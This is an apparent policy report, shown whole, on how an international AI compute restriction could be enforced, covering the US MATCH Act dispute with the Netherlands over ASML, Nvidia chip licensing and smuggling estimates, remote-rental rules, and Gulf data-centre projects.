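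The bill's provision on repairs matters most for an AI restriction because it is the only measure in the dispute that would reduce what existing machines can make. IO+ reports that the Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough ASML machines for three years of expansion, so a ban on new sales would have little effect on them at first. But without ASML's maintenance, Chinese factories would start producing more faulty chips within 12 to 18 months.

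The notice period weakens the measure by giving Chinese customers time to stockpile. At their recent rate of about €2.3 billion a quarter, they would spend another €3.8 billion on ASML's machines, parts and services in 150 days, and twice that in 300. They would probably buy faster with a deadline approaching. The committee's text addresses this risk by requiring officials who grant an extension to report what they have done to prevent stockpiling.

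ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, has warned that a full ban on servicing could cut the company's revenue by 14 to 15 percent and its operating income by 16 to 17 percent, according to IO+. The lost revenue would equal almost three-quarters of the sales ASML expects in China this year, so the estimate presumably includes machines that customers would no longer buy. Dassen also argues that limits on sales push Chinese companies to build their own tools faster. Members of the Dutch parliament made a similar case in a letter to Congress, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026).

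This argument has some support, since Chinese toolmakers won a much larger share of their home market while the controls were tightening. But the Chinese government wanted to replace foreign machines long before 2022, and nobody can tell how much of the increase the controls caused. The argument also matters less for a short pause than for a restriction that must last for decades. Faults would rise within 18 months of a servicing ban, long before China could make enough immersion DUV machines to replace ASML's.

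### The Dutch campaign against the bill

The Dutch government objects mainly to the United States deciding Dutch export policy. *Dutch government pushes back on US MATCH Act* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in November the Dutch foreign ministry called measures that reach beyond American borders "unacceptable between partners". The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament on 26 November that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that the MATCH Act might leave ASML unable to do any business in China. The cabinet would rather judge exports case by case. In June, Sjoerdsma had argued that export controls work best when countries cooperate "out of conviction", according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026).

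On 25 November the foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, also spoke against such measures during a visit to Beijing, according to People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026). Chinese state media have an interest in playing up a quarrel between allies, but the European Union's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, objected in similar terms five days later. On 2 December the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise". Emmanuel Macron, standing beside him in Paris, said that Europe must show solidarity when a member state comes under economic pressure, Chen (2026) reports in *US bid to extend China tech curbs ‘comes at allies’ expense’*.

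The bill nevertheless gained support in Washington. In July its supporters moved to add it to the annual defence act, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Reiners (2026), in *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe*, thinks the bill looked unlikely to pass until November, when reports emerged of Nvidia chips being smuggled to China. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it to the defence act along with two bills on chip exports. He was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*.

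Negotiators had softened the bill by then. Faisal reports that ASML would need US permission to service restricted machines in China, whereas an earlier draft banned such work outright. Faisal also reports that the deadline for allies was again 150 days. How much the change helps ASML depends on how often US officials grant permission. The April text seems to have required them to treat servicing requests like sales requests, with a presumption of refusal.

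The bill was still not law on 8 December. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, said it was too broad and might be delayed until 2027 if Congress couldn't amend it in time, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). He still expected enough support for limits on advanced chip technology. Sjoerdsma was due in Washington that week to argue against the bill again.

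Japan has at least as much at stake as the Netherlands. The bill would affect Nikon, Canon and Tokyo Electron, and China provides a larger share of Tokyo Electron's sales than of ASML's. South Korea and Taiwan have less reason to fight the bill, since it covers the makers of chipmaking machines and parts, while their largest companies make chips. The official views of Tokyo, Seoul and Taipei on the bill are unclear, so they may not share the Dutch position.

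### What Pax Silica commits its members to

The Netherlands joined Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that cooperate on chips and AI, on 23 June 2026. Sjoerdsma signed its declaration in Washington during a trip he made mainly to argue against the MATCH Act. The United States had launched the group in December 2025, and Japan, South Korea, Britain and Australia were already members. The Netherlands had waited in order to act with its European partners, and the European Commission signed on the same day.

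Members promise to protect sensitive technology and to coordinate their supply chains so that they rely less on China. The declaration is a statement of intent. It sets no common list of controlled goods, does not require members to copy American export rules, and has no penalty for members that don't coordinate. It doesn't limit anyone's AI development either, and members want secure supplies so that they can build more AI.

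The Dutch cabinet could therefore sign and still oppose the MATCH Act. Gore-Langton explains that the cabinet hoped to look like a reliable partner and so persuade Congress that the existing limits on ASML were enough. A regime could negotiate through the group, which already includes most of the governments that matter for supply, but should not count a country as covered just because that country is a member.

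### Dependence or coercion

One reading of this history is that the four will follow Washington, whatever they say in public, because they have no alternative. ASML makes the light sources for its EUV machines in San Diego. TSMC earned about 70 percent of its 2024 revenue in North America. South Korea and Japan host American troops, and Taiwan would need American help to survive a Chinese attack. The Dutch record also supports this reading. The ban on EUV sales to China has lasted seven years, through several governments, and The Hague has tightened its other controls twice since 2023. The dispute over the MATCH Act is about going further, and the Dutch government has not threatened to undo its existing controls.

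On the other reading, each round of pressure makes the next one harder. Governments have resisted American export law before. In June 1982 Ronald Reagan tried to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline with equipment based on American technology. The British and French governments ordered their companies to deliver anyway, and Reagan lifted the ban within five months. After the United States tightened its rules on satellite parts in 1999, a European manufacturer designed satellites without controlled American components and sold them to Chinese operators. (It gave up some years later, when it emerged that a supplier had sold it American parts after all.)

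Reiners expects pressure on Europe to backfire by strengthening politicians who are hostile to the United States or friendly to China. European governments don't share Washington's wish to hold back Chinese AI, and Reiners argues that they benefit when Chinese developers compete with closed American ones. These governments can also point out that Washington asks ASML to give up Chinese customers while letting Nvidia keep some. Brussels was already considering retaliation at the start of December, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten calls US MATCH Act chip restrictions 'extremely unwise'* (2026).

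The 1982 precedent is weaker than it looks because European companies had already received the American technology they needed for the pipeline, while ASML and TSMC need a steady supply of American parts, software and repairs. A Dutch order to defy Washington could stop ASML's production within months. This dependence is probably enough to make these governments enforce the present controls for the next few years, and perhaps a ban on repairs too.

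The effect of one country dropping its controls depends on the product. ASML's EUV machines need Dutch assembly, German mirrors and American light sources, so China would have to win over all three governments to obtain one. Chinese factories could buy immersion DUV machines from Nikon if the Netherlands stopped selling them but Japan did not. Similarly, either Korean HBM maker could supply far more than Huawei needs. The controls on EUV machines, which have the fewest suppliers, are therefore the most secure against a government changing its policy, and those on immersion DUV machines and HBM, which limit Huawei's output today, are less secure.

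Resentment is likely to show first in weaker enforcement. A government can keep a rule but assign few officials to it, avoid investigating a distributor in Malaysia, or grant licences generously. The United States may not persist either. Reiners notes that the White House would have discretion over how strictly to apply the MATCH Act, and that Donald Trump wants good relations with Xi Jinping. Under the April text, the whole act would also expire after five years, while MIRI wants a halt that could last decades.

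### Asking the same governments to limit their own AI

Under an AI restriction, these countries would have to do more than limit their exports. In October 2025, Nvidia announced that it would supply more than 260,000 Blackwell chips to the South Korean government and South Korean companies over several years. Each is at least twice as fast as an H100, so together they would exceed 500,000 H100-equivalents, too many to exempt from a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP. South Korea would therefore have to accept the rules for its own data centres as well as control what it sells to China.

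If allies comply because they depend on American technology, the US could make future chip deliveries conditional on their accepting those rules, much as Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would. But the threat of losing chips wouldn't by itself get inspectors into a data centre in South Korea. US law can deter a company from shipping a machine, but inspectors need the consent of the government on whose territory they work.

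If coercion makes allies less willing over time to follow US controls, the restrictions need allies that believe in their purpose. Those allies would be much more likely to accept limits that applied equally to American laboratories. A rule that stopped Dutch or Korean companies from training large models while OpenAI and Anthropic continued would look like an attempt to protect the American lead. Setting the same limit for everyone would meet that objection. It would also give European governments a reason of their own to slow Chinese AI, if they thought the danger was real.

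Compensating allies for lost sales could help persuade them to adopt US export limits. The MATCH Act puts as much as $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). That is little more than 1 percent of what the five largest American technology spenders planned to invest in 2026. The committee's text would require American agencies to consider what further incentives allies might need. A fund that replaced lost Chinese sales for a few years would probably cost less than a trade war with the European Union.

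But a strict AI restriction would cost these countries much more than losing Chinese customers does. AI is the reason for ASML's record sales, and it drives demand for TSMC's most advanced processors and SK Hynix's HBM. Export controls take away only the smaller Chinese market, while a cap on AI chip production, which the MIRI draft allows, would also take away much of these companies' larger market elsewhere. The four governments' willingness to follow American controls since 2023 is therefore weak evidence that they would join a halt.

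## How chips and computing power reach outsiders

Even if every ally enforces its export controls, Chinese companies can still buy American AI chips under a US licence, buy them from smugglers, or rent chips that stay in another country. Each route adds to outsiders' computing power, but members have a much better chance of closing some routes than others.

### Licensed sales and Beijing's own limits

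The United States has changed its rules several times on which chips need an export licence. It banned sales of the best ones to China in October 2022, and Nvidia later designed the H20, about a seventh as fast as an H100, to stay within the limits. Chinese companies imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, equal to around 220,000 H100s, before Washington required a licence for them in April 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Washington relented in July, but by then the Chinese government wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips and restricted imports itself.

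The next candidate was the B30A, a planned chip with half the performance of Nvidia's flagship B300 at about half the price, so a buyer could make up the difference by using twice as many. *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), from the Washington think tank IFP, estimated how sales to China would divide the AI chips made in 2026. It assumed that American companies would make the equivalent of 6.89 million B300s and Chinese companies 167,000. With no exports and no smuggling, the United States would keep three-quarters of the American chips and gain 31 times as much new computing power as China. If China bought about a quarter of Nvidia's output, the share it bought before the 2022 controls, the ratio would fall to less than four. In the most extreme case, in which other American chip companies also sold freely, China would gain slightly more computing power than the United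 States.

The starting figure of 31 is too high. IFP also calculated the ratio for a ban under which smugglers still take 4 percent of American chips, and got 11 or 12. Chinese companies are also on course to make more than twice as much computing power in 2026 as IFP assumed. But the B30A sales would still have given China about 1.1 million B300-equivalents in one year, or more than two million H100-equivalents. That is about seven times the 320,000 H100-equivalents that members can leave outside under a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP and a 90-day training run.

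The Trump administration licensed the H200 instead, an older chip that calculates as fast as an H100 and has more memory. Officials have reviewed applications one by one since January 2026. Licence records described in Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) show that they approved 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. Companies had asked for 3.4 million. The approvals date from December 2025 to May 2026 and are marked "Approved, not shipped" in the records, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026).

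Beijing has let in only a small part of the Nvidia H200 chips that the United States has approved for sale to China. It issues import licences case by case, and by August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the Chinese government wants each company to keep most of its American allowance outside the mainland. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October and has since stopped shipping them, without explaining why or for how long. Meanwhile, around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's permission to cross the border, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

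These numbers are hard to reconcile. At the 2025 price of an H100, roughly $31,000, the quarter's sales would amount to fewer than 80,000 chips, while 600,000 would cost almost $19 billion. Either the count is too high, or Nvidia recorded most of the Hong Kong chips in other quarters or not at all.

If the count is right, though, those chips are already outside American control. US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, and Beijing could admit them at any time. Once housed and powered, they could perform 10^27 FLOP in 48 days. IFP predicted in October 2025 that China's import restrictions would probably end soon or shrink, because Chinese chipmakers couldn't meet demand. The restrictions have lasted more than a year, so Beijing seems to value its chip industry more than IFP expected. A coalition that forbade some AI development couldn't count on the restrictions continuing, since a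 Chinese government that wanted to build the forbidden system would have a strong reason to let the chips in.

### How smugglers work and how Epoch AI counts them

Smugglers usually start with a legal sale. A company in a country allowed to buy the chips orders servers and passes them to brokers who send them to China. Selling the chips is legal in China, so dealers there advertise fairly openly.

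The biggest known case involves Supermicro, an American server maker. US prosecutors accuse several Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion of servers with Nvidia chips through a front company, which ordered far more than it could store or use. According to the indictment, $510 million worth of them went to China in April and May 2025.

Every chip smuggled into China must leave the legal supply chain and then reach a user there. Epoch AI therefore estimates the total both from the chips that leave the supply chain and from the chips that reach users in China.

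For its first estimate, Epoch AI adds up the smuggling alleged in indictments and press investigations, which comes to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Cases involving Supermicro and Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, account for nearly nine-tenths of that. Epoch AI then discounts the total, because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, and scales the result up for undetected smuggling. It guesses that between 10 and 80 percent of smuggling is detected, with a median of 25 percent, based partly on comparisons with tax evasion and corporate fraud. This gives a median estimate of 530,000 H100-equivalents.

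The second estimate multiplies the number of dealers in China by the chips each one sells. Reporters found more than 70 dealers in one investigation and nearly 100 online shops in another. Epoch AI assumes between 38 and 150 dealers in 2024 and between 20 and 200 in 2025, most selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. It adds a small number for buyers who bring in chips without a dealer, and its median estimate is about 700,000 chips.

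A computer simulation repeatedly draws random values for these uncertain numbers and combines the two results, giving more weight to the first. The overall median is 660,000, about a third of China's computing power. At the top of the range, 1.6 million, smugglers would have supplied most of China's computing power.

The two halves agree fairly well, but this is weaker support than it looks, because both ranges are so wide that they were almost certain to overlap and some of the same cases appear in both. Two earlier estimates are also similar. The Center for a New American Security put smuggling in 2024 at 140,000 chips, and ChinaTalk put the total through 2025 at 452,000 H100-equivalents. But ChinaTalk built on the Center's figure, and Epoch AI borrowed the Center's method of counting dealers. The most important input is the detection rate, which nobody has measured.

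Trade records provide a more independent check. Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.2 billion more in imports from Malaysia than Malaysia recorded in exports to China. One would expect such a gap from smuggling, because a smuggler has to deceive officials in the exporting country but has much less reason to lie to Chinese customs. At the prices in the Supermicro case, $3.2 billion would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents, a little more than a quarter of Epoch AI's median. Some of the gap may come from ordinary bookkeeping differences, since customs offices often disagree about where goods came from. But Malaysia is only one route, so the trade records fit a smuggled total in the hundreds of thousands much better than one in the tens of thousands.

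Tighter export rules can also increase smuggling. Epoch AI estimates that smuggling tripled from 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025, partly because the United States stopped H20 sales in April. The *Financial Times* reported that smugglers moved more than $1 billion of chips in the next three months. The recent prosecutions may have reduced the flow since then.

Foreign components for AI chips have also reached China. In October 2025, IFP wrote that every known teardown of a Huawei AI chip had found a processor from TSMC and memory from Samsung or SK Hynix, which Huawei had stockpiled before the controls tightened. Inspectors who count only finished Nvidia chips would miss such purchases.

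### Renting chips in other countries

A Chinese developer can rent chips in Malaysia and train a model on them remotely, which American law generally allowed until November 2026. Estimates of chip smuggling don't include this remote use. The Commerce Department gave no figure for it when it announced new restrictions, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026). Public ownership data don't show it either, because they assign rented chips to the owner rather than the renter.

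A single large company that rents out chips can supply a lot of computing power, however. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, which leaves about 50,000 missing. If the 86,000 are the same mix of models that Epoch AI assumes for the missing chips, they equal about 190,000 H100s. That is well over half of the computing power that can remain outside the restriction under a 10^27 ceiling.

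The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, filed the new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. Anyone who supplies advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world now needs a licence if they know the data centre will provide a significant amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo, or to those companies' foreign subsidiaries. An operator that takes on such customers after buying its chips also needs a licence. One that already had such customers must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or risk losing future supplies. Officials will judge applications case by case, so the rule doesn't amount to a ban.

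The rule separately requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. American companies building there are exempt if the exporter files reports. In the same document, the bureau formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era plan for licensing chips worldwide that the government had never enforced. That plan would have come closer to what an AI restriction needs, because smugglers can avoid a rule that covers five countries by moving to another one.

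"Significant" means a total processing performance of more than 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's total processing performance is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 750 H100s. Customers could reach the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP by using that many for 38 days, without anyone needing a licence. Under a ceiling of 10^27, the threshold is much stricter than necessary. To finish in 90 days, a developer would have to rent just under the limit at more than 400 data centres. The rule counts linked sites together, so connecting them for one training run would probably break the rule.

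The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos for a social media app. ChinaTalk estimates that the big Chinese apps' recommender systems use about 30,000 H100-equivalents, which suggests that honest use of this exemption would be fairly small. But the same chips can train a language model, and the company renting them out may have to look at what the customer is running to tell the difference. The rule also depends on what suppliers know, which gives Chinese customers a reason to rent through a company that appears Singaporean.

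A week after filing the rule, the bureau put Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on the Entity List, its list of restricted buyers. Suppliers now need a licence to send them anything that US export law covers, and officials will normally refuse one. The bureau's stated reason, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), is a "significant risk" that the companies are or will become involved in diverting advanced chips. The bureau doesn't claim that they have diverted any. Investigations continue in Singapore and the United States, according to Liang's *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (2026). Epoch AI considers it possible that none of the missing 50,000 chips went to China.

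The United States put Megaspeed on the Entity List only after the company had gone 17 months without buying chips from Nvidia. American investigators opened the case in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American and Singaporean officials inspected a site, according to *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). The listing can still do some damage, because listed companies struggle to get spare parts and software updates for the machines they have, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed* (Stanciuc, 2026).

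### What better checks could recover

The table applies the earlier formula, assuming 40 percent utilisation, to the chips that have reached China or Hong Kong by each route. It leaves out rented chips because nobody has a total for them.

| Chips | H100-equivalents | Approximate time to reach 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| H20s imported before April 2025 | 220,000 | 130 days |
| H200s waiting in Hong Kong | 600,000 | 48 days |
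| Smuggled by the end of 2025, low estimate | 290,000 | 100 days |
| Smuggled by the end of 2025, median | 660,000 | 44 days |
| Smuggled by the end of 2025, high estimate | 1.6 million | 18 days |

The median estimate of smuggled chips is about twice what the ceiling allows over 90 days, and the low estimate is only just within it. The chips would be hard to pool because some dealers sold them a few hundred at a time. H20s would be especially hard to pool because it takes almost seven to match one H100.

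Location checks are the most promising way to reduce future smuggling. Each chip would carry a secret key and use it to reply to messages from servers at known locations. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a quick reply proves that the chip is near the server. A chip in southern Malaysia can reply to a server in Singapore within a few milliseconds. If the chip were in Guangzhou, about 2,600 kilometres away, the round trip would take at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler could disconnect the chip, but the missing replies would alert the manufacturer months before a court case would.

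The checks could prevent a lot of smuggling. IFP, which names the proposed Chip Security Act as one way to strengthen enforcement, assumes that smugglers would otherwise take 4 percent of American output in 2026, or about 275,000 B300-equivalents (at least 550,000 H100-equivalents). But to keep ten years of smuggling below 320,000 H100-equivalents, members would have to stop about 93 percent of the 2025 flow, and that figure excludes chips already in China. Chips sold without the feature would keep working unless their owners agreed to install it, which smugglers' customers have no reason to do.

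Checking customers requires no new hardware. The front company in the Supermicro case had nowhere to put its servers, so asking to see its building and electricity contract should have made a supplier suspicious. But prosecutors accuse the supplier's own employees of running the scheme, so someone other than the seller has to do the checking. Governments make mistakes in these checks too. Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips* describes an investigation that found empty offices and unknown addresses, which shows why a licence can't replace a visit to the customer.

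Customer checks could in principle recover all rented computing power, because a provider that discovers a forbidden customer can cut it off the same day. A smuggled chip, by contrast, stays where it is after the authorities learn about it. Rental is therefore the least dangerous of the three routes, if the provider's government cooperates and the provider identifies the real customer behind any shell companies. The checks have to work before a training run finishes, because the customer can keep a model it has already trained.

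More inspectors would help most with big buyers. Two cases make up nearly all the chips in Epoch AI's list, so repeated counts at the largest data centres in a few countries would probably find more smuggling than thousands of random visits would. One count isn't enough, because an owner can ship the chips out the next morning. Some visits also aren't real inspections. Nvidia sent staff to the site of one broker's $120 million order because it was so large, but they went to check that the equipment was properly installed, and Epoch AI still counts those chips as smuggled.

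The Megaspeed case suggests that inspectors would also need a government willing to act on what they find. Extra staff in Singapore wouldn't have shortened the delay in listing the company. According to the US Treasury secretary, four departments had wanted it listed for months while the Commerce Department held the decision.

Closing one route may push customers towards another, as the H20 ban appears to have done. If the November rule prevents Chinese companies from renting chips in Malaysia, some will pay more for smuggled chips, and members will lose track of computing power they could previously have switched off. A regime would do better to strengthen location checks before it restricts rental, or to let outsiders keep renting limited amounts under supervision, as the MIRI plan would at first.

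## Gulf states as new centres of computing power

Members can cut off a forbidden customer's access to rented chips only if the government of the country where the chips are located cooperates. This matters especially in the Gulf, where states or ruling families control the main companies building AI data centres. The United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia and Qatar make no AI chips, but they have money, energy and land, and American companies are helping them build some of the largest AI sites planned outside the United States and China.

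### What is running, half-built or only announced

The biggest project is a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, which the American and Emirati presidents unveiled in May 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). Its first gigawatt, Stargate UAE, is meant for OpenAI. The Emirati AI company G42 leads the project. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, who controls G42, is the UAE's national security adviser and its president's brother.

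No part of Stargate UAE was in service in early December 2026. G42's data-centre company, Khazna, had finished the first two buildings and was about to start testing them, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. Nagraj (2026) reports in *UAE–US AI Campus* that Khazna was also due to deliver a separate 100-megawatt data centre in Ajman.

| Project | Stage in December 2026 | Power | H100-equivalents |
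|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE, first two buildings | Built, not yet in service | 200 MW | 253,000 |
| Ajman, UAE | Nearly complete | 100 MW | about 125,000 |
| Rest of Stargate UAE | In preparation, expected around January 2028 | 800 MW | about 1.8 million |
| Rest of the Abu Dhabi plan | Announced | 4,000 MW | about 8 million |
| Oxagon, Saudi Arabia, first part | Under construction | 100 MW | 125,000–200,000 |
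| All of Humain's plans in Saudi Arabia | Mostly announced | over 6,000 MW | about 12 million |
| Qatar's partnership with Brookfield | Announced | perhaps 500 MW | about 1 million |

The figures for Stargate UAE come from Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, which projects 2.02 million H100-equivalents for the full gigawatt. The other chip counts are rough conversions that assume the same computing power per megawatt. This method gives about 10 million H100-equivalents for the whole Abu Dhabi campus. Epoch AI's older dataset gives 20 million, presumably because it allows for more efficient chips by 2030.

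Humain, a Saudi state-owned AI company, has begun work with the developer DataVolt on the first 100 megawatts of a planned 1.5-gigawatt campus on the Red Sea, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026). In November 2025 it announced plans to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US authorises export of advanced semiconductors to companies in Saudi, UAE* (2025). In September it was trying to raise an initial $2.5 billion, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026). At Stargate UAE's projected cost of $38 billion per gigawatt, that would pay for only about 66 megawatts, though Humain can presumably borrow much more.

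The Qatari figure in the table is the least certain. It comes from dividing the $20 billion data-centre partnership between Qatar's sovereign wealth fund and the Canadian investor Brookfield by Stargate UAE's cost per gigawatt. *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the three countries' announced plans at a total of 8 to 10 gigawatts. Such totals are rough, since the Emirati campus and Humain's target alone add up to 11.

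The full Stargate UAE would have 2.02 million H100-equivalents, or about 1.6 percent of the world's computing power in early 2028 if the world's stock keeps growing at its recent rate. But it could reach a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP in two weeks.

### Washington's terms

The UAE gets American chips under a deal between the two governments. The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate's data centres in the United States, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Reuters reported in May 2025 that a draft of the deal allowed 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, with a fifth for G42 and the rest for American companies. One year of G42's share would be about enough to fill the first two buildings of Stargate UAE.

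The first approvals were much smaller. In November 2025 the Commerce Department let G42 and Humain each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, on condition that they met "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. Outsiders cannot judge how rigorous these requirements are without seeing them, and the Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026), which favours the sales, urges the department to publish them.

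In July 2026 Washington dropped the licence requirement for most of the important Emirati buyers. The new rule, the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), lets these buyers receive advanced AI chips without a licence:

- Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces
- G42 and Core42, its cloud-computing company
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries

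Everyone else in the UAE, including other state-owned companies, still needs a licence, though the department intends to look favourably on applications involving MGX, an Emirati investment company that helped found Stargate. The rule does not limit the number of chips.

The approval for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027. If they have not become American companies by then, they must apply again. The expiry affects only future deliveries. The rule doesn't define what becoming American involves. A new headquarters would put G42 more firmly under American law, but the buildings would still be in Abu Dhabi.

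Ending licensing removes a check inside the American government. Earlier licences for G42 were contentious, partly because it might serve Chinese customers. In *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026), a former Commerce official says the new system leaves officials no room for that debate. The UAE is the only country in its new export category that belongs to none of the international export-control groups. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected to the rule, citing reported concerns about diversion to China and saying that the royal behind G42 had secretly bought 49 percent of a Trump cryptocurrency company.

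Some limits on Chinese use remain. According to Mondaq, guidance from May 2026 confirmed that a company with a Chinese headquarters or parent needs a licence to receive the chips, even in the UAE. The remote-access rule of November 2026 should also apply to large rentals to companies based in China. Mattone (2026) reports in *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* that critics had warned in July that G42's computing power might end up rented to Beijing.

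Saudi Arabia did not get the same treatment, so Humain still has to apply for licences. Qatar and the UAE signed the non-binding Pax Silica declaration in January 2026.

### What the war in Iran changed

The United States and Israel attacked Iran at the end of February 2026, and Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March, Iran damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. These were ordinary cloud sites, but Iran later threatened Stargate UAE and published a map of its location, which is near an air base that American troops use. Amazon's services in the region were still disrupted in September.

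Shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf, mostly stopped. Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) predicted in April that a long closure would affect Gulf investment in AI companies more than data centres, because oil and gas exports fund that investment. CSIS cites a Goldman Sachs projection that a prolonged conflict could shrink Qatar's economy by as much as 14 percent, the UAE's by about 5 and Saudi Arabia's by about 3. The World Economic Forum (2026) expected a lasting slowdown as investors moved AI projects to safer places.

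The evidence since then favours the Middle East Institute's argument that the war had not changed the basic case for building in the Gulf. Khazna finished the first 200 megawatts in the year it had planned to, and Brookfield confirmed its Qatari partnership. By November, Gulf funds were reportedly discussing joining a $20–30 billion financing round for OpenAI (Lee 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). But Khazna had started those buildings before the war, and companies seldom announce that they have cancelled projects at the planning stage, so a slowdown could still appear in 2027 or 2028.

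The war has already affected the design of the Abu Dhabi campus. According to The Straits Times, officials will probably spread capacity beyond the first gigawatt across the country. They are considering air defences, underground data halls and, for the most sensitive data, sites inside mountains. G42 insists that work is progressing as planned.

Spreading the chips across many sites protects them from Iran but would make them harder to inspect. An inspection regime could keep permanent staff at one huge campus and count everything that entered. With a dozen sites, some of them under a mountain and holding military data, it would need more people and much more Emirati goodwill.

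### Whether a host could keep the chips and use them

Supporters of the Gulf deals treat these sites as American computing power located abroad. The Middle East Institute argues that the United States needs such partnerships to have more computing power than China. One could similarly argue that an American restriction would cover most of the chips at these sites, because American companies will use them. If American law forbade OpenAI from training a model with more than 10^27 FLOP, OpenAI could not do so in Abu Dhabi either.

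This works while the American company is there. But OpenAI will probably be a tenant at Stargate UAE, using chips and buildings owned by G42. A ban on large training runs might remove much of OpenAI's reason to rent them. G42 would then have many idle chips and a strong reason to find another customer.

Suppose the UAE broke with the regime and seized Stargate UAE, and members stopped sending chips, parts and software that day. The installed software would keep working without updates, since ordinary AI chips don't need the manufacturer's permission to run. At 40 percent utilisation, the 253,000 H100-equivalents planned for the first two buildings would reach 10^27 FLOP in 114 days. At the failure rate that Meta recorded, and with no repairs, about 5 percent of the chips would fail in that time. About half would still work after four years, and those could reach 10^27 FLOP in less than eight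 months. The full gigawatt would reach 10^27 FLOP in two weeks and 10^28 in less than five months.

A cut-off would therefore come too late to prevent a single forbidden run, but it would do far more damage to a government that wanted a lasting AI industry. A host country that sided with China would keep its existing chips but get very few more, because Huawei's entire output in 2026, about 880,000 H100-equivalents, would fill less than half of Stargate UAE, and Chinese companies want those chips themselves.

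The estimate of 114 days assumes engineers who can run a huge cluster well. OpenAI's engineers would presumably leave, and Epoch AI cites a GovAI researcher who observed that the UAE has a limited local workforce. If utilisation fell to 20 percent, the run would take about 230 days, which would give other countries more time to respond. But China, which has many AI developers and too few chips, could supply the missing engineers.

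The UAE's computing power matters little if China is not a member, because China's own stock of around three million H100-equivalents is already enough to exceed a 10^27 ceiling, and the first two Emirati buildings would add only about 8 percent to it. But if China and the United States have both joined, the UAE could be one of the largest gaps left in the regime. By 2028 it would have too much computing power to leave out even under a 10^28 ceiling, if outsiders were willing to train for five months.

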